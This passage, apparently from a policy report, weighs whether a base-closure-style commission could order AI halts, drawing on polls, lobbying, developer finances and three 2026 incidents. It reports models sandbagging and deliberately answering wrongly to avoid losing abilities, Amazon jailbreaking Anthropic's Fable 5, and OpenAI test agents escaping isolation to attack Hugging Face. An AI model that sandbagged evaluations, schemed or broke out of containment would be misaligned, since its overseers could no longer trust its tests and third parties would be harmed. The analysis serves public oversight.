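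The 86% may still be roughly right, because the requirement is easy for most people to support. Someone who thinks a shutdown will never be necessary can still support having a switch, just as he would a fire extinguisher. The institute's earlier polling also suggests that most people favor caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) describes a survey of 1,001 people that YouGov ran for the institute, in which 72% preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. But 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% opposed one, so 30% had no clear view even before anyone had described the agency's powers.

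Voters disagree much more about who should be in charge. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten wanted careful development rather than a race with countries like China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that voters split over who should oversee AI: 28% chose the industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the President. About one in ten wanted no regulation. An emergency shutdown order would probably come from the executive branch, which few of these voters preferred. But the question was about oversight in general, and people might accept a President acting in an emergency even if they would not want the President as a regular supervisor.

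They also have little confidence in the parties. About four in ten adults in the September poll trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Polls comparing the parties give contradictory results. In the same month, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic lead. This uncertainty might help a commission, because neither party has yet made AI safety its own cause. Distrust helped the base-closure commission too, but an AI commission would also need agreement on its purpose.

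Agreement on the power to stop AI could also break down over international coordination. A halt in one country may achieve little if developers elsewhere continue. Fox News (2026) found voters almost evenly divided in May over whether the United States should coordinate AI rules with other countries. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while six in ten Republicans preferred that the country act independently.

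### Support for a halt now

None of these polls asked whether a particular AI system should stop running on a particular day. The closest thing to a real vote was a set of 41 local ballot contests over data centers in November 2026. Opponents of development won 40 of them, according to Mills (2026), *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped builders. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said there was little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions.

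These voters imposed limits on an industry, so their votes are stronger evidence than poll answers. But they were deciding about buildings near their homes. A company that cannot build in one county can try another, and the model it planned to run there may go ahead anyway. The voters who kept data centers out were protecting their own towns, as residents did when they kept bases open in the 1980s, and they would not necessarily support a national halt.

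The exit polls appear to show broader agreement. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23% of voters in NBC's poll called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a "major" factor. Three-quarters said they would oppose a new one in their community. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), describes the combined 56% as a figure for "AI and data centers", which makes it sound more like a verdict on AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), read the result as a mandate for Congress to address AI policy.

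CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives a similar figure, over half, but it may not be independent confirmation. NBC and CBS were among six news organizations that used the same exit poll in 2025 (CBS News, 2025), and they may have shared one again. CBS also found that most voters expected AI to do more harm than good, and that those voters were the ones who opposed data centers nearby. Views of data centers and AI are therefore related, even though many people give local reasons for their opposition.

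The 56% also looks less impressive beside the roughly nine in ten voters who called government corruption a major factor, and the similar share who said so of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). When people had to choose one issue, few chose AI. An NBC poll in October found that 3% considered AI data centers the country's most important issue, as Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, told the panel that Mills covered that AI came last in his post-election survey, at 1%, though the same respondents put AI companies near the top of the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. Reason argues that 3% is still far more than a poll would have found in 2024, and that some concern about data centers is counted as concern about the cost of living because people worry about electricity prices.

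These numbers mean that a legislator is unlikely to lose many votes by voting to restrict AI companies, but not that voters would punish him for failing to order a halt. Legislators' own views are less settled than their constituents'. A month after the election, lawmakers had several bills and drafts but no clear consensus on the core ideas, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A new group called Irreplaceable had just begun a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which is a sign that it did not yet have the votes.

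Agreement that AI is risky is broad, and agreement that the government should be able to shut it down may be broader. Both are probably more widespread than interest in surplus bases was in the late 1980s, when few people outside the affected towns thought about them. But condition 1 requires politicians to accept that someone must lose, and the surveys show no sign that they accept this for an AI halt.

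### How well AI systems persuade

Public support for regulation might also weaken if AI systems, or people using them, tried to change minds. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports the largest test of this kind of persuasion. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part in three experiments with 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a model that was trying to change their view. The researchers compared them with people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

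Conversations with an AI model changed people's opinions roughly 40% to 50% more than a short message written by the same model. The most persuasive setup moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 if they had disagreed at the start. Models became up to 51% more persuasive with extra training for persuasion, and up to 27% more persuasive when told to use a particular strategy. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference. The models persuaded mainly by presenting many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the most persuasive setup, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

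The effects faded, but between 36% and 42% of the original change remained after a month. Congress had 45 days to reject a base-closure list, long enough for much of the effect of one conversation to wear off, though a persuader could start another. Giving Congress only three days to decide on an AI halt would leave little time for the effect to fade or for anyone to check the claims.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result matters because giving money away is harder than moving a slider on a survey.

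People change their minds less on questions where they already have a firm side. *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested AI models that argued for candidates before national elections. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Opinions on AI emergencies may still be as easy to change as those on the less familiar issues in the British experiments, but they could become harder to change if the parties take opposite sides.

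An AI can persuade people without manipulating them. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that when people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI model, their belief fell by about 20% and the change lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated nearly all of the model's claims in a sample as true. An AI could likewise help a legislator understand a real danger, but it could also convince him of a false one, for instance to get a competitor's model shut down.

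None of these experiments tested members of Congress. The participants were ordinary people who had agreed to talk to a machine, and most had no staff to check its claims and no public record to defend. Members are probably harder to persuade, because they also hear from opponents and vote with their party, donors and next election in mind. But they hear from constituents and aides who may have talked to the same systems. Kreps and Kriner (2023), in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation*, sent more than 32,000 letters, some written by students and some by AI, to about 7,100 state legislators. The AI letters got replies almost as often as the students' letters, within about two percentage points. The similar rates suggest that legislators could not reliably tell the two apart, though a reply doesn't mean that a legislator changed his mind.

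### Where manipulation could enter

Someone who wanted to prevent an AI halt could try to influence Congress before it adopts a procedure, the commission while it weighs the evidence, or Congress again when it votes on the result. The number of people they would have to win over differs greatly from stage to stage.

The 1988 base-closure law would have failed if 19 of its House supporters had switched sides. Rejecting the 2005 list over a veto would have taken 188 more House votes than opponents had, plus a two-thirds vote in the Senate. If an AI procedure followed the same pattern, opponents would have their best chance of stopping it before it was adopted. They could persuade members that the bill needed another year of study without convincing them that AI is safe, and existing law would let development continue in the meantime. They could also fight the procedure after adoption, as doctors'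 groups did with the Medicare board.

A commission would need fewer people to agree, since five of nine commissioners would make a majority. But all nine would depend on evidence that AI companies largely control. The base-closing rules on certified data and audits dealt with officials who might shade their figures, but an AI model could also distort the evidence by behaving differently when tested. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that models could, when instructed, do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on general tests. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024), several models deliberately gave wrong answers after finding documents saying that a high arithmetic score would lead their developers to remove some of their abilities. The researchers had contrived the situation, and getting arithmetic wrong is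 very different from hiding a weapon design. Still, a company officer could honestly certify test results like these and mislead the commission.

Commissioners would also have to interpret the evidence they received, and honest experts can disagree about what an incident means, as officials did over the outages of November 2026. A persuader could exploit that doubt without inventing anything, by repeating the most reassuring expert's estimate. FRI's skeptics show that a well-informed person may sincerely hold such an estimate.

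Most of this would already have happened by the final vote. If a package covered several developers, a ban on amendments would still prevent late exemptions, and anyone spending on campaigns could only press members to reject the whole package. But members voting on an order against a single model would be deciding whether the danger was real, and the ban would not help if someone had misled them about that.

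## Records of money: who would bear the costs

Much of the money spent to influence Congress on an AI halt would come from people who would lose money from it. Under conditions 3 and 4, their losses should be local and bearable, and nobody should know who they are when Congress adopts the procedure. Company accounts are the best evidence on both points. Anthropic's are especially detailed because it filed a prospectus on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public.

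### What a halt would cost a developer

The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. It puts the company's operating loss at $693 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Zvi, cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for third-quarter revenue. That was 45% more than in the second quarter, despite the 18-day suspension of two of the company's models after the government's June order. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

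Anthropic's spending is harder to adjust. It has promised to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, however much computing it uses. It cannot cancel most of its roughly $450 billion in cloud agreements, which run for seven to ten years. A New York Times tally, cited by The Indian Express, reaches $807 billion by including deals whose final cost depends on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver. Anthropic expects to owe Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, a supplier that is also a competitor, about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

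If the government stopped all frontier training for three months but let companies keep selling their existing models, Anthropic would still have revenue. If everything it rents from SpaceXAI stood idle, it would waste about $9.3 billion, or 7% of its cash and investments in June. The actual waste would probably be smaller, because Anthropic could use some of the machines to serve customers. An order to withdraw all its models would cost it far more. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would lose about $5.6 billion in revenue each month while still having to pay most of its bills.

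Shareholders have more at stake than these sums suggest. Before the share sale, unnamed people expected Anthropic to be valued at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, puts the value at the sale at about $1.5 trillion. That is about 43 times Anthropic's $35 billion revenue in the year to September, so investors are mostly paying for growth that has not happened yet. Zvi reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. A long halt to training would threaten that plan even if the company could easily pay its bills.

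### Are the losses local?

A short halt would cost Anthropic's suppliers little, since Anthropic would still have to pay them. A long one would reduce demand for new chips and data centers, and many more people would notice. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, had a market value of about $6 trillion in October, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that it lost roughly $1 trillion within days of its chief executive's resignation in November. President Trump and Vice President Vance then pressed the board to take him back, and it did.

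The $1 trillion loss shows how quickly people with pensions or index funds could lose money, and that this President may step in when they do. According to the Associated Press, he regards the AI industry as an engine of the stock market. The figure is not an estimate of what a government halt would cost, because a resignation during a scandal is a very different event.

Business customers are just as widely spread. More than 11,900 of them each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, although the five largest supplied about a quarter of its revenue. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that the group of 11,900 included more than half of the Fortune 500. These customers could keep working if training were halted, but they would have to find another supplier if the government withdrew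 the models they use.

Whether Condition 3 is met therefore depends on the type and length of the measure. The direct costs of a three-month halt to training would fall on a few companies, which could probably bear them. A year-long halt, or an order withdrawing widely used models, would affect customers and shareholders in almost every congressional district. Such a measure would be more like the Medicare cuts, which threatened doctors everywhere, than like a base closure.

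Condition 4 is harder to meet because the likely losers are easy to name. Each round of base closures spared most bases, so most members had good reason to hope that theirs would survive. A general halt would certainly hit every frontier developer, and there are only a handful. A law that let officials stop whichever model caused a specified incident would preserve some uncertainty about who would lose. Each developer might accept it, believing that a rival's model was more likely to cause an incident. But that uncertainty shrinks after the first serious incident, which is also when Congress is most likely to act.

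### Lobbying

OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to a Financial Times report summarized in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Both companies and Nvidia spent record amounts in the third quarter. Infobae reports that their filings list $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, or $5.79 million in total. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to the companies' accounting methods, since Nvidia counts its spending under a tax-law definition and the other two use the one in the lobbying law.

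Defenders of bases in southern California spent close to $1 million on lobbying in 1995, or roughly $2 million in today's money. The three AI companies spent more than twice that in three months. The comparison is rough because other regions were also defending bases that year. The AI companies could also spend far more if they felt threatened, since Anthropic's third-quarter lobbying used only about $1 of every $8,000 of its revenue.

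The filings list what the companies discussed but not whether they lobbied for or against it. OpenAI raised cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Anthropic's list included export controls and a bill to make data centers pay for their own electricity. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that spending alone does not show that a company got what it wanted.

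### Campaign money on both sides

The companies and their investors spent much more on the 2026 elections. The table shows the main groups that campaigned specifically on AI, with figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* and UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

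| Group | Main backers | Aim | Spending | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | OpenAI president Greg Brockman; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Light federal rules | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates elected, with two races still open |
| Public First | Anthropic; Dario Amodei, its chief executive; other safety advocates | Stricter rules | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 candidates elected |
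| Guardrails Alliance | Not stated | Stricter rules | About $1.3 million | Both candidates it opposed lost; the one it supported won |

Meta also has a super PAC, a group that may spend unlimited sums on elections. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that one of the PAC's aims is to counter state regulation of AI.

Leading the Future's success rate is a poor measure of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Its biggest contest with Public First was a Democratic congressional primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost. Leading the Future then spent more than $4.1 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost even though Trump had carried the state by 18 points.

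Leading the Future also lost some support over the Bores race. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman, who had already given $25 million, dropped plans to give that much again. Donors can't rely on the politicians they help, either. The group spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who later supported state AI rules that its funders opposed.

Some much larger donations went to politics in general. Musk gave more than $445 million according to NDTV Profit, and $474 million according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that he spent about $224 million of it in Texas, where Republicans lost most of the statewide races. His businesses include rockets and cars as well as AI, so counting all of this as AI money would be misleading.

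Defenders of a base mainly influenced the members of Congress who represented it, while money linked to Leading the Future reached 36 House and Senate races, many of them in places without a frontier developer. Public First provides well-funded opposition to the industry's spending, but it wants stricter regulation rather than a halt, and its largest known donor would lose money in a halt. Irreplaceable, the only group in these records that campaigns for a general halt, started its campaign after the election.

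Opponents of a new law also need fewer votes than its supporters. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". If he is right, the industry can block a new procedure with 41 senators. If Congress created one, the same rule would make it hard to repeal, although opponents of the Medicare board got that board repealed by including the measure in a budget deal.

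### Towns that do not want data centers

Towns lobbied to keep a federal employer in the base-closing rounds, but nearly every town that voted on data centers in November 2026 chose to limit them. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* reports that the most common limit was a cap on electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts, and that some pauses lasted only 180 days. In the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, 76% and 77% of voters supported outright bans, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, as The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* reports.

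The industry lost these contests despite its spending. Technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to Data Center Resistance, a campaign group that Mother Jones cites. Even if the true ratio was much lower, these results are some of the best evidence that voters with a strong local interest can beat a much richer opponent.

The votes also suggest that representatives of these towns would face less pressure to oppose an AI halt than members of Congress with threatened bases in their districts did. Texas is expected to have about a quarter of the new American data center capacity due by 2030, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Yet it elected a governor who campaigned partly on a moratorium. If people in the places that host the industry do not see a slowdown as a loss,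 condition 3 is easier to satisfy than the company accounts suggest.

But people who already work at a data center, or whose schools depend on its taxes, may want it to keep running. Owners of existing sites may gain from the restrictions, because new competitors will find it harder to build. A halt that idled the owners' own machines would give them no such advantage.

### Paying the losers

The government could also negotiate with five or six developers in a few meetings, which would be impossible with every threatened town. It could offer, for example, to cover the developers' rent on idle computers. Anthropic's three-month SpaceXAI bill of $9.3 billion is about a quarter of what the 2005 base-closure round cost. Covering every developer would cost several times as much, but Congress has spent comparable sums on emergencies.

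Government compensation for a halt could not make up for a large fall in share prices. It might also reward the company whose carelessness caused the halt, and developers might take less care if they knew the government would cover their costs. Voters who had just rejected data centers would probably object to paying some of the world's most valuable companies to stop work.

Making every developer stop at the same time would be a cheaper form of compensation. A developer that halts loses ground to its rivals, among other things, and it would lose much less ground if they had to stop too. Some developers may even want such a rule.

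### The developers' own dilemma

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

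Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed Amodei. All this took nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Three days later, however, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model, according to a September 2026 report by ETV Bharat.

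The developers who agreed with Amodei appear to face a collective dilemma like the one in Congress. In an invented example with five developers, halting costs a company 6 but makes each of the five better off by 2, because it reduces the risk of a disaster that would ruin them all. If all five halt, each gains 10 and pays 6, so it ends up 4 ahead. A company that halts alone gains 2 and pays 6, so it loses 4. A company that continues while the other four halt gains 8 and pays nothing. Each company therefore does best by continuing, whatever the others do, but if all continue, they gain nothing. If they could only choose between everyone halting and nobody halting, all five would choose to halt.

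The companies' behavior partly fits this picture. Zvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will admit evaluators but will not slow down alone. In a post quoted by Hot Air, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which is some evidence of willingness to bear a cost. But a company that expects no agreement can endorse one at no cost, and an endorsement looks good to regulators and the public. Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

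Members of Congress could solve their dilemma by passing a law that bound them all. Developers cannot pass such a law, and an agreement between competitors to produce less may be illegal. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits. Within ten days of the essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of already making an illegal agreement that could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Altman thought the companies could start on safety without waiting for a law or an exemption (Boston 25 News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*), but a binding limit on everyone's training would probably need one or the other.

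Developers would also have to agree that a halt was worth its cost. If one of the five developers values each company's halt at only 0.5, it expects a joint halt to bring it 2.5 and cost it 6, so it refuses. Zuckerberg's remarks suggest that Meta might be in that position. A company that is behind has another reason to refuse, because a joint halt would preserve the leaders' advantage. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's plan would protect Anthropic and other established companies, since smaller ones could not afford to comply. An independent commission could answer part of that objection by setting the limits itself, provided the leading companies did not choose its members.

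The base-closure procedure still fits this dilemma better than the conflict between the public and the industry. Developers who fear the same disaster, but won't slow down mainly because their rivals won't, resemble members of Congress who wanted bases closed somewhere else. People who want the industry restrained share no such goal with companies that oppose restraint, so a package would have no common goal to protect. But the developers' agreement covers much less than an emergency halt. According to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei supports limits on speed but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

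### Competitors outside the procedure

Foreign developers could undo some of the benefit of an American halt, whereas no foreign government could take away the savings from closing an American base. Suppose foreign developers continue, so that each American company's halt benefits each of the five companies by only 1. A joint halt now brings each company 5 and costs it 6, so all five reject it, even though none has changed its mind about the danger. To break even, each halt would have to benefit each company by 1.2. Whether a package can pass therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from companies it does not bind.

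Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow some delay. He argues that slowing progress from very fast to somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage", and he wants tighter controls on chip exports to protect the lead. The political reaction was discouraging in both the United States and China. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back.

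Foreign competition matters least for an order against one malfunctioning model. Stopping a model that is attacking computer networks prevents further damage, whatever developers abroad are doing. American companies would probably lose little ground in a general halt of a few weeks if the American lead is as large as Amodei believes. Foreign competition is a much stronger objection to a halt of a year or more, because foreign developers would have time to catch up, and American companies that had accepted the halt at first would have a growing reason to ask Congress to end it.

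## What happened when AI emergencies arose in 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and in November a week of computer failures made people wonder whether AI was to blame. Each time, officials had to judge the danger quickly, using data that mostly belonged to someone else. The three events therefore test condition 6 (staff and data that both sides trust) and condition 7 (enough time).

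### The June order

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products that use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations that defend computer networks. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to stop all foreign nationals from using either product. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both products off for everyone.

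According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, said that before issuing the order, the White House had asked Amodei to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and he had declined. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding.

Lutnick relied on export-control law, under which the department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence to send a product abroad. He gave two grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. According to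 Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), an export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the 2018 power before.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Most customers use a model over the internet and never receive a copy of it, and the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that a bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which implies it did not yet have that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. But Anthropic obeyed because Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, so the order worked whether or not a court would have upheld it.

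The main evidence came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest suppliers of computing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. SiliconANGLE cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding. Lutnick's letter mentioned foreign military intelligence but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

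Anthropic then checked Amazon's finding and found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. But Anthropic ran these tests while trying to get its product back on the market. A tester at Britain's AI Security Institute had written on June 9 that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Three days later Anthropic said that nobody had yet found one, which could also be true but gives a very different impression of how secure the model was.

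It is also unclear who in the government weighed this evidence. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls. At a House hearing in July, he said that no other department had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting on a phone call and said the government had evaluated the risk itself. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce office that tests AI models. His answer left open whether CAISI had examined Amazon's finding before June 12. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. If that is right, officials changed their minds within three days because of a report from another company.

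Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national-security blacklist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, and notes that the administration had until then boasted of its hands-off approach to AI. There is some evidence against a political motive. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) reports that relations had shown signs of improving in early June, and later that month officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of its own new model, GPT-5.6, though they did not order it to, as they had with Anthropic. Commerce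 did not publish the order or its evidence at the time, so outsiders could not settle the question, whereas the Navy's critics in 1991 could at least see that its records were missing.

Anthropic said the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The 1990 base-closure Act had most of those features, including a requirement that the department publish its criteria before naming any base. But it is easy for a company to endorse a fair process in general, and Anthropic might still have fought an order that came out of one.

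### What the order cost, and how it ended

Anthropic said it was recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers could switch to a weaker one, but this was harder for businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised these businesses to find every internal tool that might call the model and to check which foreign employees could access it. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight, and French politicians urged Europeans to support their own AI companies.

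Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly that summer, and the company filed its prospectus in October. SiliconANGLE had expected the order to cost Anthropic substantial revenue and perhaps delay its share sale. The order may have done more damage to foreign customers' trust, but that is hard to measure.

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but restoring it first made sense because few people could use it and officials knew who they were. On June 30 he withdrew the remaining controls. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report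 malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change", according to his letter, quoted by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although the filter also refuses more harmless requests. Congress lost little by banning late changes to the list of base closures, because a surplus base has no fault that its owner can repair in two weeks. But a developer can sometimes repair a model, so banning changes might keep a safe product off the market.

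But the bargaining also took place in private. Lutnick obtained promises about Anthropic's future models that would not bind its competitors. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary testing scheme the President set up on June 2. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Sam Altman said of OpenAI's own restrictions, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

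### The July breach

A month later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that provides open-source AI tools. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated from the outside world. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, and only then moved to contain them. It appears to have told the public the next day, based on FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, which describes a hearing held that Wednesday.

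OpenAI identified the agents as its own a week after the attack ended. An official with the power to shut them down could not have stopped this attack, because he would not have known whose agents they were, but he could have prevented another one.

This is a problem for a law that lets officials act once a specified event has happened, because someone has to establish that it did. In July, the developer, OpenAI, was the first to do so, nine days after the attack began. Its admission is believable because it went against the company's own interests. If OpenAI had stayed silent, officials might have known about the break-in but had no suspect.

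Private groups did much of the later investigation. OpenAI, the testing organization METR and the research group Redwood published reports on August 26, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026). The reports came 46 days after the attack began. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The outside groups could check OpenAI's account against its records, but presumably needed its permission to see them.

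The legal power that Lutnick used in June would also have been poorly suited to the July incident. He had barred foreigners from using a model, but the agents in July did their damage during a company's own test, which involved no foreign customer. The government would have needed the power to halt the test.

### The November outages

The third case began on Thursday, November 12, when a fault in Microsoft's network disrupted email and other services around the world for more than a day. On Friday, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country, the longest such halt since the September 11, 2001, attacks. United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase had failures on Monday, as did Apple's services and the National Security Agency's (NSA) internal network on Tuesday.

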